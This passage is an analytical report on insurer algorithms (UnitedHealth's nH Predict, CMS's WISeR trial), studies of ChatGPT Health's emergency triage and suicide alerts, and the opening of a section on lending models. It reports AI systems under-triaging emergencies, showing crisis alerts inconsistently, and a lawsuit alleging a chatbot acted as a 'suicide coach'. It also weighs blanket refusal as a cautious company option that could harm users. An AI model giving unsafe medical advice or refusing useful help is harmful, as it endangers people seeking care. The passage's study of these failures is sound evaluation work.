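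Even by UnitedHealth's own account, the forecast has some influence, because it helps set the date of the next review. A patient with a short forecast may be reviewed earlier, and could lose cover at each review. The company says coordinators use their clinical judgement to decide the final date, but the experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that every coordinator will depart from a forecast when they should.

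A Senate subcommittee's staff report from October 2024 found that UnitedHealth denied post-acute care more often after naviHealth took over the reviews. The denial rate for prior authorization requests rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cited the report when it required UnitedHealth to hand over older documents. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as nH Predict, and any of these could have increased denials. The rate also does not measure how many denials were wrong. UnitedHealth says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization, and that coordinators have not used it for any part of those reviews since May 2023, which implies that they used it for some part before then.

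### Taking apart the 90% error rate

The complaint claims that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this figure on their allegation that the insurer or a federal administrative law judge reverses more than 90% of the denials that patients challenge. They allege this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not claim to know first-hand. Even if the figure is correct, it covers only denials that patients appealed, and the plaintiffs say about 0.2% of patients appeal.

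Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. At the plaintiffs' rates, patients appeal 20 of them and win 18, or 90%. If the 9,980 denials that patients didn't appeal were all correct, only 18 of the 10,000 were wrong, or 0.18%. If those 9,980 were all wrong, the total is 9,998, or 99.98%. The 90% figure is compatible with any error rate from 0.18% to 99.98%.

The 0.2% figure is also a poor guide to Medicare Advantage. The plaintiffs took it from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mainly serve people under 65, by the health policy research organisation KFF. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. The table applies the same calculation to both sets of figures, using 80% as the appeal success rate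 for Medicare Advantage.

| | Plaintiffs' rates, 10,000 denials | All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 10,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Appealed | 20 | 384,000 |
| Reversed | 18 | 307,200 |
| Lowest possible share wrong | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Highest possible share wrong | 99.98% | 97.6% |

The range for all insurers is still very wide, but if every reversal corrected a mistake, insurers wrongly refused care at least 300,000 times in one year.

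Some reversals may not correct a mistake, though. A doctor might send records on appeal that the insurer had never seen, so the first decision could have been reasonable given the evidence at the time. Patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Those with strong cases may appeal more often, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all denials. But the sickest patients, or those without family to help, may be unable to appeal even when the insurer is clearly wrong.

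The plaintiffs' appeals do not fit the 90% figure well. The complaint describes seven first appeals to outside reviewers by Kell, Clemens and a third plaintiff, Frank Perry, and the reviewers reversed UnitedHealth only once. Seven appeals are too few to estimate a rate, and people who lost appeals had more reason to join the lawsuit. The outside reviewers could also be wrong. But if a reversal is proof that a denial was wrong, a failed appeal should count as evidence that a denial was correct, unless there is a reason to treat the two differently.

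The plaintiffs' lawyers also say that over 80% of prior authorization denials are reversed on appeal, a lower figure they took from a senator's statement at a 2023 hearing on Medicare Advantage. It is close to the 2023 rate for all Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not they used nH Predict, and it also leaves out denials that nobody appealed. So although it is better supported than the 90% figure, it doesn't measure the system's accuracy either.

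### A sample that would measure the error

To estimate how many denials are wrong, researchers would need a random sample of all denials, including those that patients accepted. Independent doctors would review the records available on the day of each denial, without knowing whether the patient appealed or what nH Predict had forecast. At least two doctors should review each case, because how often they disagree shows how clear the standard is. A sample of 400 would be enough for a useful estimate. If the doctors found that 20% of those denials were wrong, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

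The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a review of this kind in 2022. The office examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. It found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved the care. This is a much better estimate of wrong denials than any reversal rate, but it covers all kinds of care, and the week fell just before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans.

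To estimate how many wrong denials nH Predict causes, an insurer could show coordinators its forecast for a random half of patients and withhold it for the rest, as the Dane County researchers did with the bail score. Reviewers would then compare wrong denials in the two groups, because even a perfect overall count would not show how many the forecast caused. They should also check approvals, since a system that prevented wrong denials by approving everything would waste money.

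UnitedHealth has agreed to give the plaintiffs a sample of administrative records from the people they want to represent. If the sample is random and includes patients who never appealed, the plaintiffs' experts could use it to produce the first real estimate of this insurer's rate of wrong denials.

### Four standards for a wrong denial

The reviewing doctors would still need to agree on what makes a denial wrong. The plaintiffs rely mainly on the judgement of the treating doctor, who has examined the patient and knows what the patient's home is like. Kell's doctor expected her to need about three months in a facility, so by this standard UnitedHealth was clearly wrong to end her cover after two weeks. But treating doctors can be overcautious, and a facility paid by the day has a financial reason to keep patients longer.

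Medicare's own rules are narrower, covering a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient there. A patient who needs therapy only three times a week, or who could have it at home, does not qualify, even if going home would be hard. Kell still could not walk and was waiting for another operation when the outside reviewer rejected her second appeal, finding that she no longer needed skilled nursing care. Her doctor and the reviewer could both have been right, because a patient can be unable to manage at home without needing daily skilled care.

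An insurer could compare each patient with the average recovery of similar people. This is a reasonable way to notice unusually long stays but a bad reason to end one, because it would most often be wrong about the patients who take longest to recover. Federal rules now forbid basing a decision on this comparison. According to The Hospitalist, a Medicare Advantage plan may not use an algorithm to decide medical necessity instead of considering the patient's own circumstances. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must also review any denial based on medical necessity.

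Cost control is the remaining standard, and insurers have a serious case for it. UnitedHealth argues that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly because private plans are better placed than the government to control spending. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has described such reviews as a way to reduce inappropriate care. Money spent on days of care that patients do not need cannot go towards lower premiums or other treatment, and many patients would rather recover at home.

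This leaves open how many wrong denials are acceptable for each unnecessary day avoided. Clemens's facility charged her about $372 a day. At that price, ten unnecessary days would cost an insurer about $3,720, whereas ending cover ten days too early could lead to a fall and a brain injury. The insurer pays for unnecessary days, but the patient suffers most of the harm when cover ends too early, so an insurer that considers only its own costs will end cover too readily.

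### What the Minnesota court will decide

In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed part of the case to continue. UnitedHealth had argued that the plaintiffs could not sue because none of them had completed Medicare's appeals process. Tunheim excused them from this requirement because, if their allegations were true, as he had to assume at this stage, almost nobody could finish the process. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued new denials whenever patients won and paid the few claims that got close to the final stage.

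But the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, because the Medicare Act overrides state law on how these plans decide what to cover. The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. UnitedHealth's documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about their care, and the court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should have covered.

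The case is therefore about human review, and a win for either side would not establish the system's error rate. The plaintiffs could win by showing that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make decisions it had promised physicians would make, even if most of the denials were medically correct. UnitedHealth could win even if many of the decisions were wrong, as long as it showed that physicians made all of them.

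Judge Tunheim recorded in his ruling that UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict, but in a 2026 filing the company described coordinators using it routinely. The earlier denial may have been narrower than the judge's summary, since an Optum spokesperson had told Becker's that the tool guided care planning but did not determine coverage (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

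In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records from its internal AI review board and any estimates of what it expected to save on post-acute care by buying naviHealth. It does not have to hand over the system's source code, its data or the medical guidelines behind it. Emails and training materials may reveal how staff used the forecasts, but without the data the plaintiffs will find it hard to test the forecasts' accuracy.

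The parties also disagree about what the plaintiffs could recover. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) proposes compensating members for what they overpaid for their insurance or, alternatively, for the harm from the broken contract. The overpayment would be easier to calculate for a large group, but it could be small for someone like Kell, who paid $130 a month in premiums and lost about $10,000. UnitedHealth has since added a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

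A trial is still at least a year away. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent all affected members, and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In September, Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and asked both sides to propose other new dates. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists a further scheduling order on 18 September, so the May deadlines may have changed.

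Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky. The court's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* granted part of Humana's request to dismiss the case and denied the rest. A California case against Cigna concerns a different system, PxDx, which allegedly let doctors reject claims in batches at about one a second. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, a judge has allowed that case to proceed. If the allegation is true, doctors approved each denial without enough time to review the patient's medical record.

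### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Several states now require a clinician to make the final decision when an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, reserves these denials for physicians and other qualified professionals. It also bars AI tools from relying only on data about groups of patients, which is close to what the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of doing. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgement. Texas goes further and bans automated systems from making such denials, even in part.

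These laws give little protection to patients like Lokken, because the Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. Tunheim dismissed the plaintiffs' claims under the laws of Minnesota, Oregon and California for this reason. Medicare Advantage members depend mainly on the federal rules, which CMS enforces.

Many working Americans also fall outside the state laws. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. When an employer's health plan wrongly denies treatment, ERISA allows a court to order the plan to pay for it and sometimes to cover the employee's legal fees. The court generally cannot award compensation for injuries caused by going without care, or damages to punish the insurer. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $10,000 treatment may therefore risk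 little more than having to pay the $10,000 later, and it will pay nothing if the patient gives up.

A rule requiring a clinician to make each decision is easier to enforce than a limit on wrong denials, because an inspector can check who signed the decision. But UnitedHealth says its physicians already make every denial, so by its own account it would already comply. A stronger rule would make insurers record how long the clinician spent on the case, which documents they opened and whether they saw a forecast. It would also require regular checks of a random sample of denials.

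### Medicare's own trial of AI review

In January 2026 CMS expanded prior authorization in traditional Medicare through a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The trial runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. The trial does not cover stays in nursing facilities. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment.

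CMS pays the companies a share of the money their reviews save Medicare. Suppose the share were 10% and a treatment cost $10,000. The company would earn $1,000 if its denial stood and nothing if it approved the treatment, whether or not the patient needed it. CMS adjusts payments for the quality of the reviews, which weakens the incentive to deny care but does not remove it. As in Medicare Advantage, the organisation reviewing the request gains financially from refusing it.

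On 25 March 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the trial. EFF (2026) argued that an algorithm could cause unjustified or discriminatory delays and denials, and that the public knew little about the systems CMS was using. To find out whether the trial works, CMS would need to have independent doctors review a random sample of the refusals, including those that no patient or doctor challenged. Savings alone are not enough evidence, because refusing necessary treatment saves as much money as refusing unnecessary treatment.

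## Health chatbots and emergencies: how safe advice should be tested

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that answers health questions and can connect to users' medical records and fitness apps. In the cases so far, institutions used systems to make decisions about people. With a health chatbot, patients ask the question themselves and decide what to do with the answer, often without a doctor seeing it. Seven weeks after the launch, researchers reported that ChatGPT Health had recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of emergencies. OpenAI called the study misleading, and a second research team found that results like this depend heavily on the answer format a chatbot is required to use.

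### Who uses it, and for what

OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, but it also advertised the tool as able to judge how urgently to encourage someone to see a clinician, which is close to what hospitals call triage. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) argue that people will use such a tool for triage whatever its disclaimer says. They add that HealthBench, OpenAI's own set of test conversations, includes emergency referrals.

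It is unclear how many people use ChatGPT Health. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, puts the number at about 40 million a day. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) attributes the 40 million to ChatGPT as a whole. The second attribution is more plausible, because OpenAI told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people had access to ChatGPT Health. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* describes a small group of early users, none of them in the EU, Switzerland or the UK.

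Digital Health Insights reports that roughly 70% of the health conversations happen outside clinic hours, and that more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. Many of the people asking probably could not have reached a doctor at that moment.

### The test behind the 52% figure

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to life-threatening complications of diabetes. Each came in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with measurements such as blood tests, which made 60 cases. Three doctors independently used published guidelines to judge how urgent each case was, and they agreed closely. They settled on a single correct level of urgency for half of the cases and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

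The researchers then made 16 variants of each vignette by varying the patient's race and sex, whether somebody played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance. From 9 to 11 January they sent all 960 messages to ChatGPT Health, each in a new conversation. In every message, they told the chatbot to use only the information provided, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters for urgency, and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question.

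The table gives the results for the 30 vignettes with a single correct answer. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires, and over-triage means advising more.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
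| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did best with moderately urgent cases and worst with the most and least urgent ones. When patients could safely stay at home and the message contained no measurements, it told 95% of them to see a doctor. However, according to Healthcare Brew (2026), it sent none of the patients without an emergency to the emergency department. Its stated confidence did not help identify mistakes, because for a given vignette it was not reliably higher when the answer was right.

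When somebody in the message played down the symptoms, the advice changed in 13.3% of the borderline cases, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Only about half of the changes were towards less urgent care, and cases with one correct answer showed no significant effect, so Digital Health Insights overstated the result when it described the chatbot as easily persuaded by friends and family. The study also found no significant effect of race or sex, but it had too few under-triaged cases to rule out a large disadvantage for Black patients.

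### Four vignettes and two illnesses

The 52% represents 33 mistakes in 64 responses to only four vignettes about two illnesses. Of those mistakes, 28 involved a worsening asthma attack. The other five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin.

In the asthma case, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had got only partial relief from using an inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, blood oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was rising, a sign that the patient might soon be unable to breathe adequately. ChatGPT Health noted the carbon dioxide but also that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and it usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Girish Nadkarni, a co-author of the study, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had trouble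 with cases involving an "element of time", where it had to judge how long a patient could wait.

A journal reviewer objected that four emergency vignettes were too few for such a prominent claim. In response, the researchers tested four more, all textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The researchers ran the extra cases about two weeks later, possibly on an updated version of ChatGPT Health. The larger problem is that both percentages depend on which emergencies the researchers chose to include.

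Neither percentage includes a further 24 vignettes, including suspected blood clots and internal bleeding, because the doctors accepted both "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now" as answers. ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer in 99.5% of its responses to these vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues had no data on which emergencies real users describe to ChatGPT Health, which researchers would need to estimate how often it fails in practice.

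The same reviewer observed that if changing a patient's race or insurance hardly affects the answer, the 960 responses amount to fewer than 960 separate tests. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health, in January 2026 and with these instructions, gave advice about one kind of asthma attack that was dangerous by the three doctors' standard, but it is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

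### Changing how the chatbot has to answer

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the result came from the exam-style instructions. The researchers tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work.

Their first experiment used 17 new scenarios based on the same kinds of case. Five models gave the right level of urgency in 63.6% of responses under the exam-style instructions, and in 70.1% when they received an ordinary patient's message and could answer in their own words. The gap was much larger for three of the models in one asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times per model in each format with the same content. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times,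 Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restores chatbots' performance. The researchers dropped that general claim after a second experiment, which changed one thing at a time. It used the original 60 vignettes without the 16 variants. With the original wording and lettered answers, six models were correct in 81.8% of responses, close to the 80.0% ChatGPT Health had scored on the same vignettes. The researchers then rewrote each vignette in a patient's words, keeping every fact. Accuracy fell slightly, to 78.7%, when the models answered in free text, and rose to 84.4% when they had to reply with a single letter.

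The next table shows how many responses to the four emergency vignettes recommended going to the emergency department. Two AI models classified the free-text answers, and the table gives both counts where the models disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, all variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free text | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
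| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The 50% for free text partly reflects a gap in the scale, so it is weaker confirmation of the original result than it appears. The models told these patients to get medical help the same day, but the scale jumps from "within 24–48 hours" to "emergency department now". In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, getting seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not measure them. The judges had instructions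 to score only the main recommendation, so they often recorded this as 24 to 48 hours. When the models had to answer the same message by choosing a letter, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

The conditional answer may well be better advice for a patient who has a meter and follows the instructions, but it is worse for someone who reads "today", feels too ill to check anything and goes to bed. About 60% of all the free-text answers depended in this way on information the patient still had to find or report. The test stopped after one message, so it could not show what the patient would have done next or how the model would have responded.

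A doctor on the research team also reviewed a small sample of answers, many of them chosen because they were hard to classify, and rated 20 of 23 as safe. The doctor's own choice of urgency fell within the original study's accepted range for only 6 of 15 disputed answers, and the doctor did not agree that the patient in the asthma case had to go to the emergency department. One co-author's view of such a sample cannot overturn a standard that three other doctors derived from guidelines. But any disagreement among doctors about the asthma case also applies to most of the 33 mistakes behind the study's headline result.

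Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that a chatbot's measured error rate can change greatly with the format of its answer, but their results do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. On the two emergency vignettes with measurements, the six models recommended the emergency department in all 24 responses to the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health did so in 14 of 32. The six models and ChatGPT Health all had to answer with a letter, so the format cannot explain that gap. The gap might come from ChatGPT Health's underlying model, which Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded as gpt-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.

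The second experiment did not use the 16 variants, which could also explain part of the gap. In a separate check of all the variants of the two symptom-only vignettes, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus did so in only 7 of 16 asthma messages and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis messages. Even a leading model could therefore fail under the original instructions, and a developer could not assume that another company's results applied to its own product.

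### Would a real conversation go better?

OpenAI mainly objects that people talk to ChatGPT Health over several messages and can answer its questions. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Ramaswamy and colleagues had already answered a similar objection from the journal's reviewers. They chose lettered answers so that others could reproduce the scoring, and acknowledged that open-ended answers might contain more careful advice. But they expected real conversations to go worse, because patients' messages are often less complete and organised than the study's vignettes.

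A randomised study of the public supports the researchers' prediction more than OpenAI's, at least for older models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about everyday health problems. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

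When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. People without an assigned chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users and named a relevant condition more often.

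The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out needed information, and only 7 of those participants mentioned additional symptoms later. The models also suggested several possible conditions, about a third of them correct, and participants were not much better at picking out the right ones. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

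The results make it hard to accept, without a trial, that conversation makes advice safer. The participants could send as many messages as they liked, yet they did worse than a model that received the whole case at once. However, they were not ill, and the study took place in late 2024. Companies have since improved their models, and a newer chatbot might ask better questions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues want the next test to let a chatbot ask questions and receive answers written in advance. That would be a fairer test than a single message. However, a frightened patient may not supply the right fact when asked, as a script always does. Bean and colleagues tried replacing their participants with AI-simulated patients, who chose the right care 57.3% of the time. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario were a poor guide to how real people did. A scripted test could rule out a bad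 chatbot cheaply, but a developer would still need to test a promising one with people.

### Microsoft's system that asks questions and orders tests

In October 2026 Microsoft announced much better results for MAI-DxO, a system that could investigate a case itself. *Science* published the study on 22 October, and the company described it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO coordinates AI models that act as a panel of doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what to look for in an examination. It then orders tests, and more if the results call for them, changing its list of possible diagnoses as it goes.

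Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on simulated patients based on 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to spend less on tests scored 81% on the difficult cases.

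Ordering tests provides the kind of information that the symptom-only asthma vignette left out. But Microsoft's study simulated the patient with a case file, which could supply an accurate answer to any question. MAI-DxO was therefore not tested, as Bean's chatbots were, with people who forget to mention an important symptom. A person at home at midnight also cannot get a blood test when a chatbot recommends one.

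The study compared the system with generalist physicians working alone, but hospitals would normally send such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The results therefore support the claim that the system beats one general doctor better than the claim that it beats the care a patient with a rare disease would eventually receive. The larger margin of safety may also have come mostly from better underlying models. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the study, notes that these models account for much of the improvement, that Microsoft's coordinating system added a further gain, and that MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

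Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used records of real emergency department patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and at decisions about care. In one case, it correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the current illness. The patients had already received treatment, so the model's advice could not help or harm them.

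A correct diagnosis is not enough to keep a patient safe. ChatGPT Health recognised ketoacidosis even in the responses that misjudged its urgency, and the models in Bean's study usually identified a relevant condition but did not get their users to act on it. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, concludes from recent trials that AI can match or beat clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but that this does not show it is safe or effective in real care. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. The company has not given a start date.

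### Which standard should a chatbot meet?

Most of these studies measure agreement with doctors. This is practical, because researchers can assemble a panel in weeks, and it is a reasonable way to find gross mistakes. It is less useful where doctors disagree, as they did about the asthma case. A simple agreement score also counts an unnecessary appointment and a missed emergency as equal mistakes.

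Ramaswamy and colleagues put more weight on missed emergencies, because even rare failures could kill some users of a very popular tool. The strictest version of this view is that a chatbot must never miss an emergency, but a developer could meet that standard today by programming the chatbot to send everybody to hospital.

In an invented example, 10,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and 100 of them have an emergency. A selective chatbot recognises 80 of the emergencies and wrongly sends 5% of the other 9,900 people, or 495, to the emergency department. A chatbot that sends everyone there catches the other 20 emergencies but causes 9,405 more unnecessary visits, about 470 for each extra emergency caught. If a visit costs $1,000, those visits cost about $470,000 per extra emergency. Some people would pay that to save a life, but not every emergency is fatal, and the crowding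 would make the 100 people with emergencies wait longer for treatment.

People would also learn to ignore the advice, because it would be the same for a stroke and a sore throat. If half of them ignored it, the chatbot would get only 50 of the 100 people with emergencies to hospital and would still cause 4,950 unnecessary visits. Even if a quarter of its users ignored it, the selective chatbot would get 60 people with emergencies to hospital and cause fewer unnecessary visits.

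A standard for emergencies therefore also needs a limit on false alarms. ChatGPT gets health questions from 40 million people each day, so its limit would have to be strict. Wrongly sending even 1% of them to an emergency department would cause 400,000 visits a day, although many of them are not asking about current symptoms. Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that chatbots made people overestimate urgency, but recommended watching for it so that unnecessary requests do not overwhelm health services. Most of ChatGPT Health's false alarms advised people to see an ordinary doctor, which would burden clinics before hospitals.

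Another standard is whether people do better with a chatbot than without one. A chatbot that misses 10% of emergencies would help people who would have missed 30% on their own, but endanger people who would otherwise have phoned a nurse. A trial like Bean's can measure this directly, whereas comparing a chatbot with a doctor or testing it without users does not. On Bean's evidence, the 2024 chatbots did not meet this standard, even though the models had far more medical knowledge than their users.

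Refusing to answer is the most cautious option for the company, because its chatbot then cannot give bad advice. People are left to do whatever they would have done without a chatbot. For Bean's participants, that would have led to decisions that were no worse on average, and it might have helped them identify the condition. But if a chatbot did improve people's decisions, refusing would harm them, especially at night or far from a hospital. Partial refusal is also possible. Mount Sinai's researchers advise people with chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state to seek care directly rather than rely on a chatbot, but they do not tell the public to give up AI health tools.

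The best test would be a randomised trial in which some people use a current chatbot and others use their usual sources, with missed emergencies and unnecessary visits reported separately. People could still disagree about how many unnecessary visits are acceptable to prevent one missed emergency, but they would be arguing about the consequences of using the chatbot rather than the format of an exam. The newest models in the replication were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its researchers expect the effect of the format to persist even as individual models' scores become outdated.

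### Suicide alerts and harm to users

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show people at high risk of suicide an alert that directs them to the 988 crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 224 messages, drawn from seven scenarios in which a patient described suicidal thoughts. The alert appeared for 41 of the messages. In one scenario, where the patient had identified a method, the alert appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when the researchers added laboratory results and vital signs that did not reduce the danger.

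The alert appeared in 16 of 96 messages (17%) where the patient had identified a method of suicide, and in 25 of 128 (20%) where the patient had not. Almost all of the alerts came from two scenarios. Because the difference is so small, the researchers' description to the journal, of unpredictable and inconsistent alerts, fits the results better than Nadkarni's statement in Mount Sinai's press release that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". Inconsistent alerts are still a serious problem, because under every standard above except refusal, someone who mentions a way to kill themselves should reliably get the number of a crisis line. Even a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide could display that number.

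Mistakes of this kind could affect many people. Medical Economics reports an estimate that 560,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and refers to others with signs of suicidal planning or intent. These users may be vulnerable, but the figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed them. Healthcare Brew mentions a lawsuit that accuses ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach", an allegation a court would have to test. The triage studies do not show how often chatbots injure people, because none of them followed real patients who acted on the advice.

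### What the law requires

In the United States, the FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker's statements are important evidence of that intention, so OpenAI's disclaimer has a legal purpose as well as a practical one. In 2016 Congress exempted software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and some software that supports health professionals' decisions, but the second exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly. A chatbot that gives someone with asthma advice on how long they can wait to seek care is hard to classify, because it performs a medical task that its maker says it is not intended for.

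The FDA had input on the standard for IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, before the trial results were known. The first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health began two days after the public launch, and its researchers had to choose their own standard.

Some states have set stricter limits on AI in mental health care. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law also prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own, but lets professionals use it for administrative work. That year, Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI systems can provide mental health care, and Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. These laws apply most clearly to products marketed as therapy. Someone with suicidal thoughts may turn to a general chatbot instead,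 and a ban on advertising it as a therapist would not make the crisis alert appear.

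## Lending models in the United States: whether unequal effects count as discrimination

American lenders use models to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Federal law has banned discrimination in lending since the 1970s. For most of that time, regulators held that a lender could break the law unintentionally by using a neutral rule that hurt one group more than others when a fairer rule would have served the business as well. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, abandoned that interpretation. The dispute is over whether a lender whose model refuses Black applicants more often must look for a fairer model, and how much accuracy it must give up to use one.

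### From an application to a price

Upstart runs an online platform that banks and investors use to make personal loans. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examined the platform. According to its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart's model predicts the chance that a borrower will default and the chance that they will repay early, which costs the lender interest. Upstart combines the two to estimate how much money a loan will bring in, then uses the estimate to set an interest rate and decide whether to approve the loan.

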